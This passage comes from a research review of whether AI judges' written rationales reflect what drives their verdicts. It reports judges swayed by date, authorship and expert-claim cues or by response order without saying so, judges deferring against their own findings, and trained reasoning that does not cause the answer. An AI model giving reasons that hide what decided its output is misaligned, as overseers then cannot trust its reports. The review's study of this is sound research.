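Qwen3-8B's accuracy differed by 25.4 points between good and bad rubrics, so at least a quarter of its verdicts must have changed, and more if some changes cancelled out. A random rubric raised its accuracy by only 1.4 points. A small average gain, like the 0.6-point gain from RM-R1's instruction to write a rubric, can therefore result from large effects in opposite directions.

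When GPT-5 graded the rubrics, its input identified the preferred response. It may therefore have rated rubrics as good because they favoured that response, regardless of how a neutral reader would have judged them. This weakens the conclusion that rubric quality is what matters, but the verdicts still changed with the rubrics, which is evidence that the rubrics influenced them.

As the share of bad rubrics rose from 10 to 90 per cent, their influence also grew, and the accuracy of the Qwen3-8B judge fell from 73 to 52 per cent. Kawabata and Sugawara then trained the judge to label each rubric as helpful or misleading, and to judge again without the rubric if it seemed misleading. With this training, accuracy fell only from 76 to 70 per cent. This is clearly better for a developer who wants correct verdicts, but it means that the most accurate judge in the experiment sometimes gave verdicts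 without using its rubric.

### Do critiques match the verdicts beside them?

Other studies do not change the rubric, but compare the judge's written assessment with its verdict. Mikhailov and colleagues ran a test similar to covering up the last line. They had 12 language models write a rationale and then a verdict for each criterion, and used a separate program to infer the verdict from the rationale alone. The inferred verdict matched the real one in 60.1 per cent of cases for the weakest model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, and in 86.9 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

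The program scored only 82.7 per cent on rationales written by people, so much of the apparent mismatch was its own error. Human readers did better. Mikhailov and colleagues showed them judges' rationales without the question or the responses. When the judge's verdict was wrong, readers could infer it from 87 per cent of the rationales. Only 2 per cent pointed to the correct verdict, and most of the rest were too unclear to call. Rationales therefore rarely contradicted the judge's verdict outright, even when people disagreed with it.

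Part of this agreement is trivial, because many rationales name the preferred response outright. When Mikhailov and colleagues masked such wording, the program still matched 59.0 per cent of the wrong verdicts, down from 65.8, so the judges' arguments usually supported the choice even without naming it.

In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) audited critiques of medical and scientific answers. A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, decided whether each critique supported the verdict, and counted both vague and contradictory critiques as mismatches. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) describes a similar audit that counts the two separately. In seven of eight settings, critique and verdict matched more often when the judge answered true or false than when it gave a score from 0 to 10, perhaps because a critique that lists one omission fits "false"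 better than it fits any particular number.

The critique and verdict also matched more often, again in seven of eight settings, when the judge wrote the verdict first. A critique written afterwards can't have influenced the verdict, so high consistency isn't evidence that the stated reasons did. A judge that justifies a choice it has already made may score highest on consistency.

When the smaller of Zhang and colleagues' two judges assessed several criteria at once, its critiques matched its verdicts less often, and it marked more criteria as met, especially those early in the list. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) describes a related problem, in which the verdict on one criterion changes with the other criteria in the prompt, even though the response stays the same. RM-R1 assesses all its criteria in one text, so it may be prone to both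 problems.

Mismatches can also be a matter of degree. *RealMath-Eval* (2026), which compares language models with expert graders of mathematics, includes two cases in which the judge correctly identifies the student's key error but still gives too many marks. Checking only whether the critique mentions the error would not reveal this mismatch.

### From separate scores to one verdict

The audits by Mikhailov and Zhang mostly compare one criterion's critique with that criterion's verdict. RM-R1 has to combine several criteria, and here the evidence is less comforting. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, used a prompt close to RM-R1's format. The judge compared two responses on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, considered how much each should count for the question, and then gave an overall verdict. Feuer and colleagues tested how well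 the five scores *f* predicted the overall verdict *o*:

$$o_i = \beta_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{5} \beta_j f_{ij} + \varepsilon_i$$

They also tried a version with squared terms and interactions. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* reports 10 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-32B, which matches their result with the model's reasoning switched off. With reasoning on, the five scores explained 29 per cent of the variation in its verdicts. For QwQ-32B, another reasoning model, the scores explained 48 per cent with reasoning and about 40 per cent without.

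Some of the judge's departures from the formula are surely not failures to follow the rubric, though even 29 per cent would be alarming if they all were. The formula uses the same weights *β* for every question *i*, while the prompt told the judge to reconsider the weights each time. A judge that sensibly put correctness first for mathematics and style first for a poem would therefore look erratic. Feuer and colleagues also recorded "no preference" whenever their program failed to extract an answer, which would further weaken the measured link between scores and verdicts. A fairer test of RM-R1 would use the weights it wrote for each question, and would need it to write scores as well.

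### Supplied and self-written rubrics

The judges in these experiments didn't write their own rubrics on the way to a verdict, as RM-R1 does for chat questions.

| Study | Who wrote the criteria | What the judge wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues, tests of language models | The researchers or the dataset's creators | A verdict, sometimes with scores and reasons |
| *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* | Clinicians, with reversals by Mistral-7B | A verdict on one criterion |
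| Kim and colleagues | The researchers or the benchmarks' creators | A score |
| Mikhailov and colleagues | The researchers | A rationale and a verdict for each criterion |
| Zhang and colleagues | The datasets' creators | Usually a critique and a verdict for each criterion |
| Feuer and colleagues | The researchers | Scores, thoughts on the weights and a verdict |
| Kawabata and Sugawara | The judge's own base model | Reasoning and a verdict |

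C2 comes closest to RM-R1, since a version of the same model wrote the rubrics after seeing both responses. But the judge still received the rubric as part of its instructions. A model may follow a rubric in its prompt more strictly than one it has just written, and none of these studies compared the two.

There is little direct evidence on self-written reasons. In the RationaleRM experiment that rewarded only the reasons, the model gave verdicts that contradicted them, but working judges aren't trained that way. RM-R1 learned from judgments in which the rubric, evaluation and verdict normally agree, so its contradictions are probably about as rare as those that human readers found in PRIMEAPE.

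A judge can also match its verdict to its own rubric more easily than to one it was given. A supplied rubric can count against the response the judge would otherwise have favoured, and the judge then has to choose the other response or visibly break the rubric. RM-R1 writes its own rubric, so it can pick weights that suit the response it already favours, and its verdict will then follow from the rubric.

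## Influences on the verdict that the reasons leave out

If RM-R1 favours a response before writing its rubric because the other response contains a factual error, the rationale will probably mention the error. But a reader may never find out if the preference came from something unrelated to quality, such as an author label or the order of the responses. Researchers test for this by adding an irrelevant cue to the judge's input, then checking whether it affects the verdict and whether the rationale mentions it.

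### The cue test

In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) ran a simple test of whether the date given for a response affects the judge's verdict. They took 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a collection of plain-language explanations from Reddit, and 100 pairs of short stories from LitBench, a creative-writing benchmark. After each pair they added two sentences, one dating the first response to 2025 and the other dating the second to 1950. The judge chose a response and gave a brief reason. They then swapped the dates, changed nothing else and asked the judge again.

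The verdict shift is the difference between the two runs:

$$\text{shift} = P(\text{first chosen} \mid \text{first is new}) - P(\text{first chosen} \mid \text{first is old})$$

GPT-4o chose the first ELI5 answer in 72 of 100 pairs when that answer was labeled 2025 and in 42 when it was labeled 1950. At least 30 verdicts must therefore have changed with the labels, and more if some changed in the opposite direction. The acknowledgment rate, which is the share of rationales that mention the label, was zero under every label for both GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judges wrote about clarity, fluency and completeness instead.

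Authorship labels also had an effect. GPT-4o's choices on ELI5 shifted by 18 points towards a response labelled as written by an expert rather than an unknown source. Some other shifts, such as Gemini's 4 points for recency on LitBench, are too small to mean much with only 100 pairs.

In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) extended the test to six judges and added labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. The LitBench results for recency and education are below, as percentage-point shifts towards the "new" and "educated" labels.

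| Judge | Recency shift | Rationales that mention it | Education shift | Rationales that mention it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 0% | 8 | 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 | 1% | 19 | 3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 | 0% | 35 | 6.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 29 | 5% | 74 | 13% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 0% | 65 | 1.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 | 0% | 46 | 5.5% |

Claude 3 Haiku's result for recency is the starkest. In at least 71 of 100 pairs, it chose whichever story was labeled 2025, and none of its rationales mentioned the date.

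Acknowledgment rates above zero are harder to interpret, because they cover all the rationales and not just those for verdicts that shifted. Qwen mentioned education in 26 of its 200 rationales on LitBench (13 per cent). The verdict shifted on at least 74 pairs, so even if each of the 26 rationales belonged to a different one of those pairs, at least 48 pairs would have shifted with no mention of education in either run.

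On ELI5, by contrast, recency appeared in 46 per cent of Gemma's rationales and 57 per cent of Qwen's, while the models' choices shifted by 37 and 32 points respectively. There were therefore enough mentions to cover every verdict that must have shifted. These mentions may have been faithful reports of a preference for newer answers.

A mention in the rationale doesn't prove influence on the verdict either. The author's ethnicity appeared in 46 per cent of Qwen's ELI5 rationales and 25 per cent of Gemma's, but the two models' choices showed almost no overall preference (shifts of 3 and 0 points). Gender labels produced small, inconsistent shifts in all six judges, and no rationale mentioned the labels.

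Marioriyad and colleagues hold that a faithful judge should ignore all these labels, but this combines two requirements, that the labels not influence the judge and that its rationale disclose whatever did. A 1950 explanation of genetics may well be out of date, so a sensible person might prefer the newer of two similar answers. That reason is weaker for short stories, where Claude 3 Haiku's shift was largest. Whether or not a judge should use the date, its rationale is incomplete if it leaves out an influence that decided the verdict.

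### What a missing reason shows

In both studies, the output format put the chosen response before the reason, so the reasons could not have influenced the verdicts. RM-R1 writes its reasons first. Neither study included RM-R1 or any other model trained as a reasoning reward model, so it is unknown whether RM-R1's verdicts would shift less or whether it would mention the labels more often.

The format also asked for a brief reason, and a sentence or two will leave out a lot. Leaving out an influence would be more surprising in a page-long evaluation like RM-R1's. The six judges were also general models, and all are now well behind the best available.

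A judge's stated reasons can be true even if they omit a label that affected the verdict. Suppose a judge rates story A one point better than story B on its prose, and a 2025 label adds two points to whichever story carries it. If A has the label, A wins by three points, and the judge can truthfully say that A's prose counted in its favour. If B has the label, B wins by one point. The judge may then correctly praise B's imagery, but the imagery doesn't explain why B won.

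Every pair that shifts includes a case like the second one. The judge chose each story once with labels, but it would have chosen only one of them without labels, so one of its two verdicts went to the story it would otherwise have rejected. Claude 3 Haiku therefore wrote at least 71 rationales for such stories, and it gave the date as a reason in none of them.

### Newer judges and a false expert

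A misleading cue can still change the verdicts of more recent judges. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two open-weight models as judges of other AI agents' work. The judges could run code or query a database before deciding. Brown and colleagues first took each judge's majority verdict from three runs without a cue. They then added a note saying that a domain expert had reviewed the work and confidently reached the opposite conclusion.

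The note overturned up to 40 per cent of a judge's correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the task. In one case, an agent had moved a database, and the judge confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived, both with and without the note. The judge passed the work without the note but failed it when the note was included.

A panel of language models compared the two runs for each overturned verdict. It found that in 75 per cent of cases for Opus 4.7 and 67 per cent for Sonnet 4.6, the judge had investigated much as before, stated the right conclusion and then deferred to the note. A reader is more likely to notice this than to notice that Claude 3 Haiku did not mention dates, because the evidence in the text contradicts the verdict.

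An expert's opinion is also more relevant to a verdict than a date on a story, and deferring to it is sometimes right. A note pointing to the correct verdict changed 30 per cent of the verdicts that Sonnet 4.6 had got wrong without a note. A one-line instruction to distrust earlier reviews cut harmful changes from 18 to 5 per cent of its correct verdicts, but also cut helpful changes from 30 to 12 per cent of its wrong verdicts.

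Longer reasoning seems to make judges less susceptible to simpler cues, such as a claimed majority opinion or a detail about the author's identity. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) compares judges with their extended reasoning switched on and off. Leaving aside padded responses, which changed verdicts more often, it reports that verdicts stayed the same in 91 to 94 per cent of cases with reasoning and in 83 to 91 per cent without it. RM-R1's verdicts may therefore shift less than those of the six older judges.

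### Explanations that change while the verdict stays

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, studied how labels affect a judge's explanation as well as its verdict. Five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters compared pairs of summaries. In most of the experiments, the same language model had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other, so neither should have won. The study presented the summaries to the judges under five conditions.

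| Condition | What the judge sees |
|---|---|
| Blind | No labels |
| Truth | One summary labelled as a language model's work, the other as the work of older software |
| Flip | The same labels, swapped |
| Placebo | A badge that sounds credible but carries no information |
| Reveal-After | The swapped labels, then the original ones after the first verdict |

For the paraphrases, "Truth" and "Flip" are simply the same pair of labels in two arrangements, since one model wrote both texts.

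To measure how far an explanation changed when the verdict did not, Tapwal and colleagues turned each explanation into a list of numbers that represents its meaning (an embedding) and calculated

$$\delta(x,y) = \frac{1-\cos(x,y)}{2}$$

Explanations written with labels differed from those written without them by about 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (opposite), even though the verdicts were the same.

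That figure is suspiciously high. A drift of 0.75 requires a cosine similarity of −0.5, and two explanations about the same summaries would rarely differ that much. In the same study's tests with padded summaries, drift was only 0.08 to 0.28. The larger numbers may instead be the share of explanations that changed by more than some threshold, a measure Tapwal and colleagues also define.

The explanations probably changed, but the cause is less clear. Drift was high under all the label conditions, including the uninformative badge, so some of it may be rewording that any change to the prompt would cause. A judge could also have given different but equally true reasons for the same choice. The result is still a reason not to treat one explanation as a fixed record of how a judge decides.

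The Reveal-After condition had a clearer effect, with 76 to 85 per cent of verdicts changing after the judge was told that the labels had been the wrong way round. The correction itself may have caused some of these changes, because it could suggest to the judge that its first answer was wrong.

### Fixing the evidence before scoring

Tapwal and colleagues' remedy, Proof-Before-Preference, splits the judgment into three steps. The judge first writes notes on accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, supporting each note with a quotation or reference, but gives no verdict. It then scores each summary from 0 to 5 on every criterion, using only these notes, which it can no longer change. The third step combines the scores into a verdict.

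With this procedure, only 5 to 22 per cent of verdicts changed after the labels were corrected. Tapwal and colleagues also tested padding by adding redundant text to one summary. The share of verdicts favouring that summary rose by 4 to 11 percentage points with a plain prompt, but by at most 2 with Proof-Before-Preference.

A third prompt listed the same four criteria but did not fix any evidence beforehand. It did worst against padding, with a rise of 9 to 14 points. This suggests that naming criteria, as a rubric does, can give a judge more ways to justify a superficial preference. But the printed version of that prompt puts the verdict before a short explanation, so the judge chose without a written assessment to work from. RM-R1 is closer to Proof-Before-Preference in this respect, because it writes its assessment before its verdict.

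Part of the improvement comes from ties. Without labels, Proof-Before-Preference judges called 82 to 94 per cent of the paraphrase pairs equal, while judges with the plain prompt almost never did. A tie is the right answer for two paraphrases, but RM-R1 can't give one because it has to choose A or B. A Proof-Before-Preference judge also sees the labels while it writes its notes, so a label could still influence which passages it quotes. Tapwal and colleagues tested only summaries and reported no confidence intervals, so the size of the benefit for other tasks is uncertain.

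### The order of the responses

Developers can keep author labels out of a judge's input, but two responses have to appear in some order. Their order could therefore influence any judgment RM-R1 makes.

*Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) tests whether the order of the responses affects the verdicts of the two 7-billion-parameter RM-R1 models. On InfoBench, which tests how well responses follow instructions, the Qwen variant scored 81.8 per cent with the responses in one order and 69.9 per cent with every pair reversed. Across six sets of pairs, its accuracy varied with order by an average of 4.6 points, and the DeepSeek variant's by 6.2. Another reasoning reward model, RRM-7B, varied by 22.1 points.

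The most stable model in the test, Rubric-ARM, varied by 1.3 points. It writes its rubric from the user's request alone, before a judge sees the responses, so the order of the responses can't affect the criteria. Its training also differs from RM-R1's, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause of its stability.

These averages understate how many verdicts depend on order. If reversing the responses corrects ten verdicts and spoils ten others, accuracy stays the same. Position-consistent accuracy avoids this problem because it counts a pair only if the judge is right in both orders. Comparing it with ordinary accuracy gives an estimate of the hidden changes. Let *a* be the average accuracy over the two orders, *c* the position-consistent accuracy and *d* the share of pairs that the judge gets right in only one order. Each of those pairs contributes half a point to the average, so

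$$a = c + \frac{d}{2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad d = 2(a-c)$$

*ConsistRM* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports both kinds of accuracy for RewardBench. The last column below is calculated with the formula, assuming that the paper's ordinary score is close to the average of the scores for the two orders.

| Qwen3-4B as a judge | Ordinary accuracy | Right in both orders | Right in only one order (estimate) |
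|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 78.6% | 69.7% | 17.8% |
| After outcome-only training | 80.0% | 71.4% | 17.2% |
| After ConsistRM training | 80.3% | 74.2% | 12.2% |

Outcome-only training made the judge slightly more accurate but left about one verdict in six dependent on the order of the responses. ConsistRM, which uses no human labels, rewards verdicts that agree with the model's own earlier and current majority choices, with a small bonus for critiques that resemble the model's other critiques of the same pair. It reduced this order dependence by about a third. On JudgeBench, it raised position-consistent accuracy from 50.0 to 56.1 per cent, compared with 51.1 for outcome-only training.

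In *ReflectRM*, Qin, Liu and colleagues (2026) also trained the judge to compare two of its own analyses and pick the better one. The preferred analysis in each training example was the one that had led to the correct verdict, so this still supervises the reasons indirectly. The figures are averages of position-consistent accuracy over five benchmarks.

| Base model | Before training | Outcome-only training | ReflectRM |
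|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54.3% | 59.7% | 64.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 59.8% | 61.0% | 63.7% |

Qin and colleagues attribute the gain to verdicts that depend more on the analysis and less on the order of the responses. That may explain part of the gain, but ReflectRM also writes eight judgments per pair, compares the most confident one with each of the other seven, and takes a vote among the winners. With a single judgment, the trained 4-billion-parameter model scored 61.7 per cent, only two points above outcome-only training. *Judging the Justification* also reports that rewarding reasons that support the verdict improved position consistency.

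The order of the responses matters most when they are close in quality, as Pan and colleagues note in their survey of reward modelling. The ReflectRM results fit this. On PPE-Preference, a set of human choices between chatbot answers, the untrained Qwen3-4B had an ordinary accuracy of 60.1 per cent but was right in both orders on only 34.9 per cent of a 1,000-pair sample. By the same formula, it was right in only one order on about half the pairs.

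A judge with no overall preference for either position can still be unreliable. The generative reward model in *Writing-Zero* (2025) favoured the second response after its first stage of training, and reinforcement learning then brought its choices close to an even split. But a judge would also split its choices evenly if it wrongly favoured the first response in half of the pairs and the second in the other half.

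The order of the answers now affects stronger judges less. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) found that LLM judges from 2026 hardly changed their verdicts when two answers swapped places. Order can still matter on harder material. In *FormalRewardBench* (2026), which uses formal mathematical proofs, Claude Opus 4.5 chose correctly 85.0 per cent of the time when the correct proof came first and 69.7 per cent when it came second.

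The order of responses can't affect a scalar reward model that scores each one separately, but the order of items within a single response can. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that reward models' accuracy depended on where the correct option appeared in a list of possible answers.

Some order effects can be detected in a judge's internal activations, which researchers have used to predict which verdicts will flip, but they are much harder to find in the rationale. In *Tampered ML* (2026), judges compared an original machine-learning research design with a version that contained a planted flaw. When a judge chose the original in only one of the two orders, the study checked the rationale from that run. Claude Opus 4.6 had identified the planted flaw in 92.0 per cent of these rationales, and the smaller Haiku 4.5 in 75.7 per cent. The reasons were usually sound and may well have contributed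 to the verdict, but the same judge chose the flawed design when the order was reversed.

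## Does the written reasoning cause the verdict?

The cue tests change what a judge reads to find influences that its rationale leaves out. To find out whether the rationale itself affects the verdict, researchers have to interfere with the judge's reasoning. They can make the judge answer without writing any reasoning, cut its reasoning short, or replace part of it with an argument for the other side. They can also alter the judge's activations, the numbers that the network computes at each layer.

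### Two conditions for faithful reasoning

*RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) formally defines faithful reasoning in a way that applies to any of a model's written outputs. It divides an output *o* into its reasoning *r*, an optional explanation *e* and the final answer *a*, then identifies the answer each part supports, which it calls that part's stance *S*.

The first condition is stance consistency, written χ(*o*) = 1. Each part must support the same answer as the text before it, or else point out what was wrong with that text. The second condition is causal influence. The researchers begin the model's reasoning with a flawed argument for a different answer, let the model continue, and compare the new output *o*′ with the original. The planted argument had an influence if either the reasoning or the answer changed sides:

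$$\kappa(o,o') = \mathbb{1}\big[S(r_{\text{new}}) \neq S(r) \ \text{ or } \ S(a') \neq S(a)\big]$$

The model counts as faithful on a question only if χ(*o*), χ(*o*′) and κ(*o*, *o*′) all equal 1. Han and colleagues leave out questions on which the model already agreed with the planted argument, since nothing should change there.

In the Berlin Wall example, response A gives 1989, response B gives 1991, and the judge normally argues for A and chooses it. An experimenter could begin the judge's evaluation with a paragraph claiming that the Wall fell in 1991.

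| What the judge does next | Consistent | Influenced | Counts as faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts 1991 and chooses B | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Accepts 1991 but chooses A | No | Yes | No |
| Argues for 1989 without mentioning the earlier claim, and chooses A | No | No | No |
| Points out that 1991 is wrong, and chooses A | Yes | No | No |

The last row shows a weakness in the definition. A judge that openly corrects the error does what a user would want, and the correction may well have caused its verdict, but the printed formula counts this as a failure. The judge in the first row gets credit for accepting something false, but this is less of a problem because the definition deliberately separates faithfulness from accuracy.

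### What RM-R1's accuracy can show

Chen and colleagues did not run a test of this kind. As evidence that reasoning matters, they compared the accuracy of RM-R1 with that of models they trained to give only the answer. All the models below started from the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The averages are calculated from the individual scores, so two differ slightly from the printed ones.

| Training | Data | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB | Average |
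|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | Full | 90.9 | 75.4 | 65.9 | 77.4 |
| Distilled reasoning, then answers only | Full | 91.2 | 76.7 | 65.4 | 77.8 |
| RM-R1 | Full | 91.4 | 79.1 | 73.0 | 81.2 |
| Answers only | About 9,000 pairs | 88.8 | 74.8 | 66.9 | 76.8 |
| Distilled reasoning | About 9,000 pairs | 89.0 | 76.3 | 72.0 | 79.1 |

On the full data, RM-R1 beats the answer-only model by 3.8 points on average, but by only half a point on RewardBench. Most of the difference comes from RMB. GPT-4 supplied RMB's labels, so RM-R1 could have gained some of those points by learning to judge more like other language models.

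The models in the full-data comparison also differ in both reasoning and training method, because RM-R1 used reinforcement learning and the answer-only model used supervised training. The two models in the bottom rows both used supervised training, so the reasoning model's 2.3-point lead there is better evidence that reasoning helps. The model in the second row first trained on judgments with written reasons and then trained to answer directly, and it scored only 0.4 points higher than the plain answer-only model. Training on good reasons was apparently not enough without writing them at test time, although the later training on bare answers may have erased what the model had learned.

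Chen and colleagues also found that accuracy rose as they raised the limit on the judge's output from 512 to 8,192 tokens. They trained a separate model for each limit, so the result shows that judges become more accurate when they learn to reason at greater length, but not how cutting one judge's reasoning short would affect its verdict.

These averages, like the small gain from the rubric instruction, can hide larger effects in opposite directions. A gain of 4 points could mean that reasoning corrected 4 per cent of verdicts and spoiled none, or that it corrected 24 per cent and spoiled 20. In the first case, reasoning didn't change whether the other 96 per cent were correct. The gain doesn't show which rationales made a difference. On RewardBench, a model from the same starting point scored 90.9 without writing any reasons, so RM-R1 could probably have reached most of its correct verdicts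 there without them. It may have relied on them anyway, and its accuracy can't show whether it did.

Reasoning can also improve a verdict even when the rubric and its percentages have no effect. Each extra token, whatever its content, gives the network another round of computation before it answers. A single remark in a long rationale, such as a note that a date is wrong, may also determine the verdict.

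### Removing the explanation

A cleaner comparison tests the same judge with and without its explanation. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this with general LLM judges in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, using a benchmark called SAGE, which has 650 questions with six answers each. The judge compares every pair of answers in both orders, and SAGE measures how often the two verdicts differ. The answers in the easy set came from six models of very different ability, while those in the hard set all came from a single model.

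When prompted to give only a verdict, most judges became less consistent. On the hard set, Qwen3-30B's consistency got 52 per cent worse, while DeepSeek-V3's held steady or improved slightly. Feng and colleagues conclude that weaker judges depend more on their explanations than the strongest ones do.

The two models do differ, but the difference doesn't fit the conclusion well. With explanations, Qwen3-30B gave mismatched verdicts on 41 per cent of the hard pairs and DeepSeek-V3 on 47 per cent, so Qwen3-30B was not the weaker judge by SAGE's measure. The result does show that writing an explanation changed many of Qwen3-30B's verdicts. It doesn't show whether they became more accurate, since a judge could be perfectly consistent by always choosing the longer answer.

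Feng and colleagues also had judges write one rubric per question and reuse it for every pair of answers. Mismatches between the two orders fell by 16.1 per cent. Contradictions across a set of answers, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, fell by 11.0 per cent. They infer that judges otherwise change their criteria to suit each pair of answers. RM-R1 could do the same, since it writes a new rubric for each pair.

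### Cutting the reasoning short

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tracked what happens to a model's reasoning when training rewards only correct answers. Their first measure, Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR), cuts the reasoning off after *k* of its *T* tokens and makes the model answer. Let *p*ₖ be the probability that the model then gives its original answer, and *p*ᴛ the probability with the reasoning complete. The measure averages the difference over all the possible cuts:

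$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}\big(p_k, p_T\big)$$

JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. With base-2 logarithms, it is 0 when the two probabilities are equal and 1 when one is 0 and the other is 1. If the model is sure of its answer before it starts reasoning, CIR is close to 0.

Their second measure, Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR), tests whether the reasoning is complete enough for someone else to use. A program deletes the answer from the text, and another model, GPT-4o-mini, tries to work out the answer twice, once with the question and once without it. The reasoning scores 1 if both answers match and 0 otherwise.

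Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 kinds of puzzle. CIR fell on 19 of them and SR fell on 17. By the end of training, CIR was below 0.1 on 18 of the 40. In one task involving rearranging matrices, accuracy improved while the reasoning shrank to a vague plan with no intermediate steps.

They then trained the same model to answer the puzzles directly. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, the direct version was about 5 points more accurate on average. Where either measure was high, the reasoning version was about 18 points more accurate. So on many tasks the model had learned to write reasoning it didn't need. RM-R1's half-point lead on RewardBench would fit this pattern but can't confirm it.

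Two changes to the training helped. For eight tasks with almost no causally important reasoning, Yu and colleagues first had the model imitate explanations by a stronger model, o3-mini. With 64 or 512 of these, CIR ended at about 0.4 after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.05 without them. Accuracy also rose, from about 30 per cent to between 50 and 63. The other remedy used no expert explanations and added one of the measures to the reward:

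$$r_{\text{train}} = r_{\text{outcome}} + \beta\,\text{CIR}$$

Rewarding either CIR or SR generally improved both, and accuracy stayed about the same.

*CRoS* (2026) raises a serious objection to this kind of reward. Cutting reasoning short also removes information, and a model can exploit that by putting less useful information in its reasoning. Its answer then depends more on guessing and is more likely to change wherever the cut falls, so the reward goes up although the reasoning is worse. *CRoS* reports that models trained with such rewards did write shorter and less informative reasoning, which often failed to derive the answer. Yu and colleagues found the opposite, since SR rose along with CIR. Anyone who trained a judge with this reward would also need to check the content of its rationales.

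These results carry over to reward models only in part. RM-R1's Qwen variants imitated about 8,700 judgments before reinforcement learning, which is encouraging because 512 explanations were enough to help here. But Yu and colleagues worked with models of at most 7 billion parameters and favored puzzles with many possible answers. They found reliable increases in CIR and SR only where accuracy rose by more than 50 points, which is impossible for a judge that starts out guessing between two responses.

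The scale of the measure also depends on the number of possible answers. Suppose a judge choosing between two responses is undecided until its last sentence and then becomes certain. The probability of its final verdict goes from 0.5 to 1, a divergence of 0.31. In a puzzle with thousands of possible answers, the same late decision takes the probability from nearly 0 to 1, and the divergence is close to 1. A CIR of 0.15 would therefore be low for such a puzzle but fairly high for a judge like RM-R1.

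### Planting a contrary argument

Han and colleagues applied their definition to 12 open models, using 7,186 problems in seven areas. OpenAI's o3 wrote the planted arguments. It also labelled the stance of each part of the output, and its labels agreed closely with those of human annotators. The models were unfaithful in 49.7 per cent of cases.

Chen and colleagues built the 7- and 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek variants of RM-R1 from two of the 12 models. The figures are the percentages of cases in which these two starting models were faithful.

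| Starting model | Code | Mathematics | Legal decisions | Paper review | All seven areas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 38.3 | 29.5 | 70.6 | 81.5 | 61.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 29.0 | 32.6 | 91.0 | 75.1 | 64.2 |

Of these tasks, paper review is the closest to what a reward model does, since the model decides whether a scientific paper is acceptable. The high scores on this task are mildly reassuring, but they cover only about 40 per cent of the papers. For most of the rest, the model already agreed with the planted argument.

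Mathematics and code have the lowest scores, which Han and colleagues attribute to silent corrections, where the model continues from a planted mistake but reaches the right answer with no mention of the mistake. In the DeepSeek and Qwen models, the inconsistency usually appeared late, between the new reasoning and the final explanation or answer.

This matters for the reasoning branch, where a reader can check RM-R1's own solution. If RM-R1 behaves like its starting models, it may sometimes write a wrong solution and still choose the correct response. The reader would find the mistake and wrongly conclude that the verdict rested on it.

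After adjusting for differences between models and between tasks, Han and colleagues found a correlation of 0.09 between accuracy and faithfulness, which is indistinguishable from zero.

They also found that adding reinforcement learning after supervised training lowered faithfulness from 60.1 to 46.3 per cent in MiMo-7B and from 61.4 to 50.9 per cent in Olmo-3-7B. They suspect the cause is rewards that score the final answer and the format but not the connection between the reasoning and the answer. RM-R1's Qwen variants went through the same two stages in the same order.

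This is hard to reconcile with the puzzle experiments, in which imitation before reinforcement learning made reasoning matter more. A version of MiMo-7B trained only by reinforcement learning was faithful in 58.7 per cent of cases, well above the version trained in both stages. The two studies may measure different things. Yu and colleagues cut short the model's own reasoning, whereas Han and colleagues gave the model someone else's bad argument, which a well-trained model has good reason to reject. The MiMo versions also differed in how many cases qualified for the test. Neither study is a sound basis for predicting whether RM-R1's training made its rationales more or less influential.

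### Looking inside the judge

Researchers have also looked for the verdict in judges' activations. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict something, such as which response people preferred, from those activations. Patching is an intervention in which the researcher copies activations from one run into another to see whether the verdict changes.

*Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) studied 64 open-weight evaluators, including 50 LLM judges, on LLMBar, a benchmark whose adversarial pairs make the worse response look better. The judges' verdicts agreed with the human labels 45.6 per cent of the time, but probes trained on the same judges' activations reached 84.6 per cent. Much of the probes' accuracy came from simple features such as length, which predicts the labels well on this benchmark. With length and eight other surface features removed, the probes still reached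 68.6 per cent.

They patched 41 of the judges, copying in activations from a run with the two responses swapped. The median depth at which patching first flipped the verdict was 58 per cent of the way through the network. A standard method for reading the verdict from the activations detected it only at 91 per cent. They tried only ten depths, with 8 to 12 pairs per judge, so these positions are approximate. They also traced some of the judges' position bias to a small set of attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Disabling the most important ones reduced the bias by 33 to 54 per cent, while disabling random heads reduced it by about 3 per cent.

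Mukherjee and Sitaram keep three claims apart:

- Information is decodable if a probe can recover it from the activations.
- A component has causal influence if changing it changes the verdict.
- The judge used the information if it actually relied on it to reach its own verdict.

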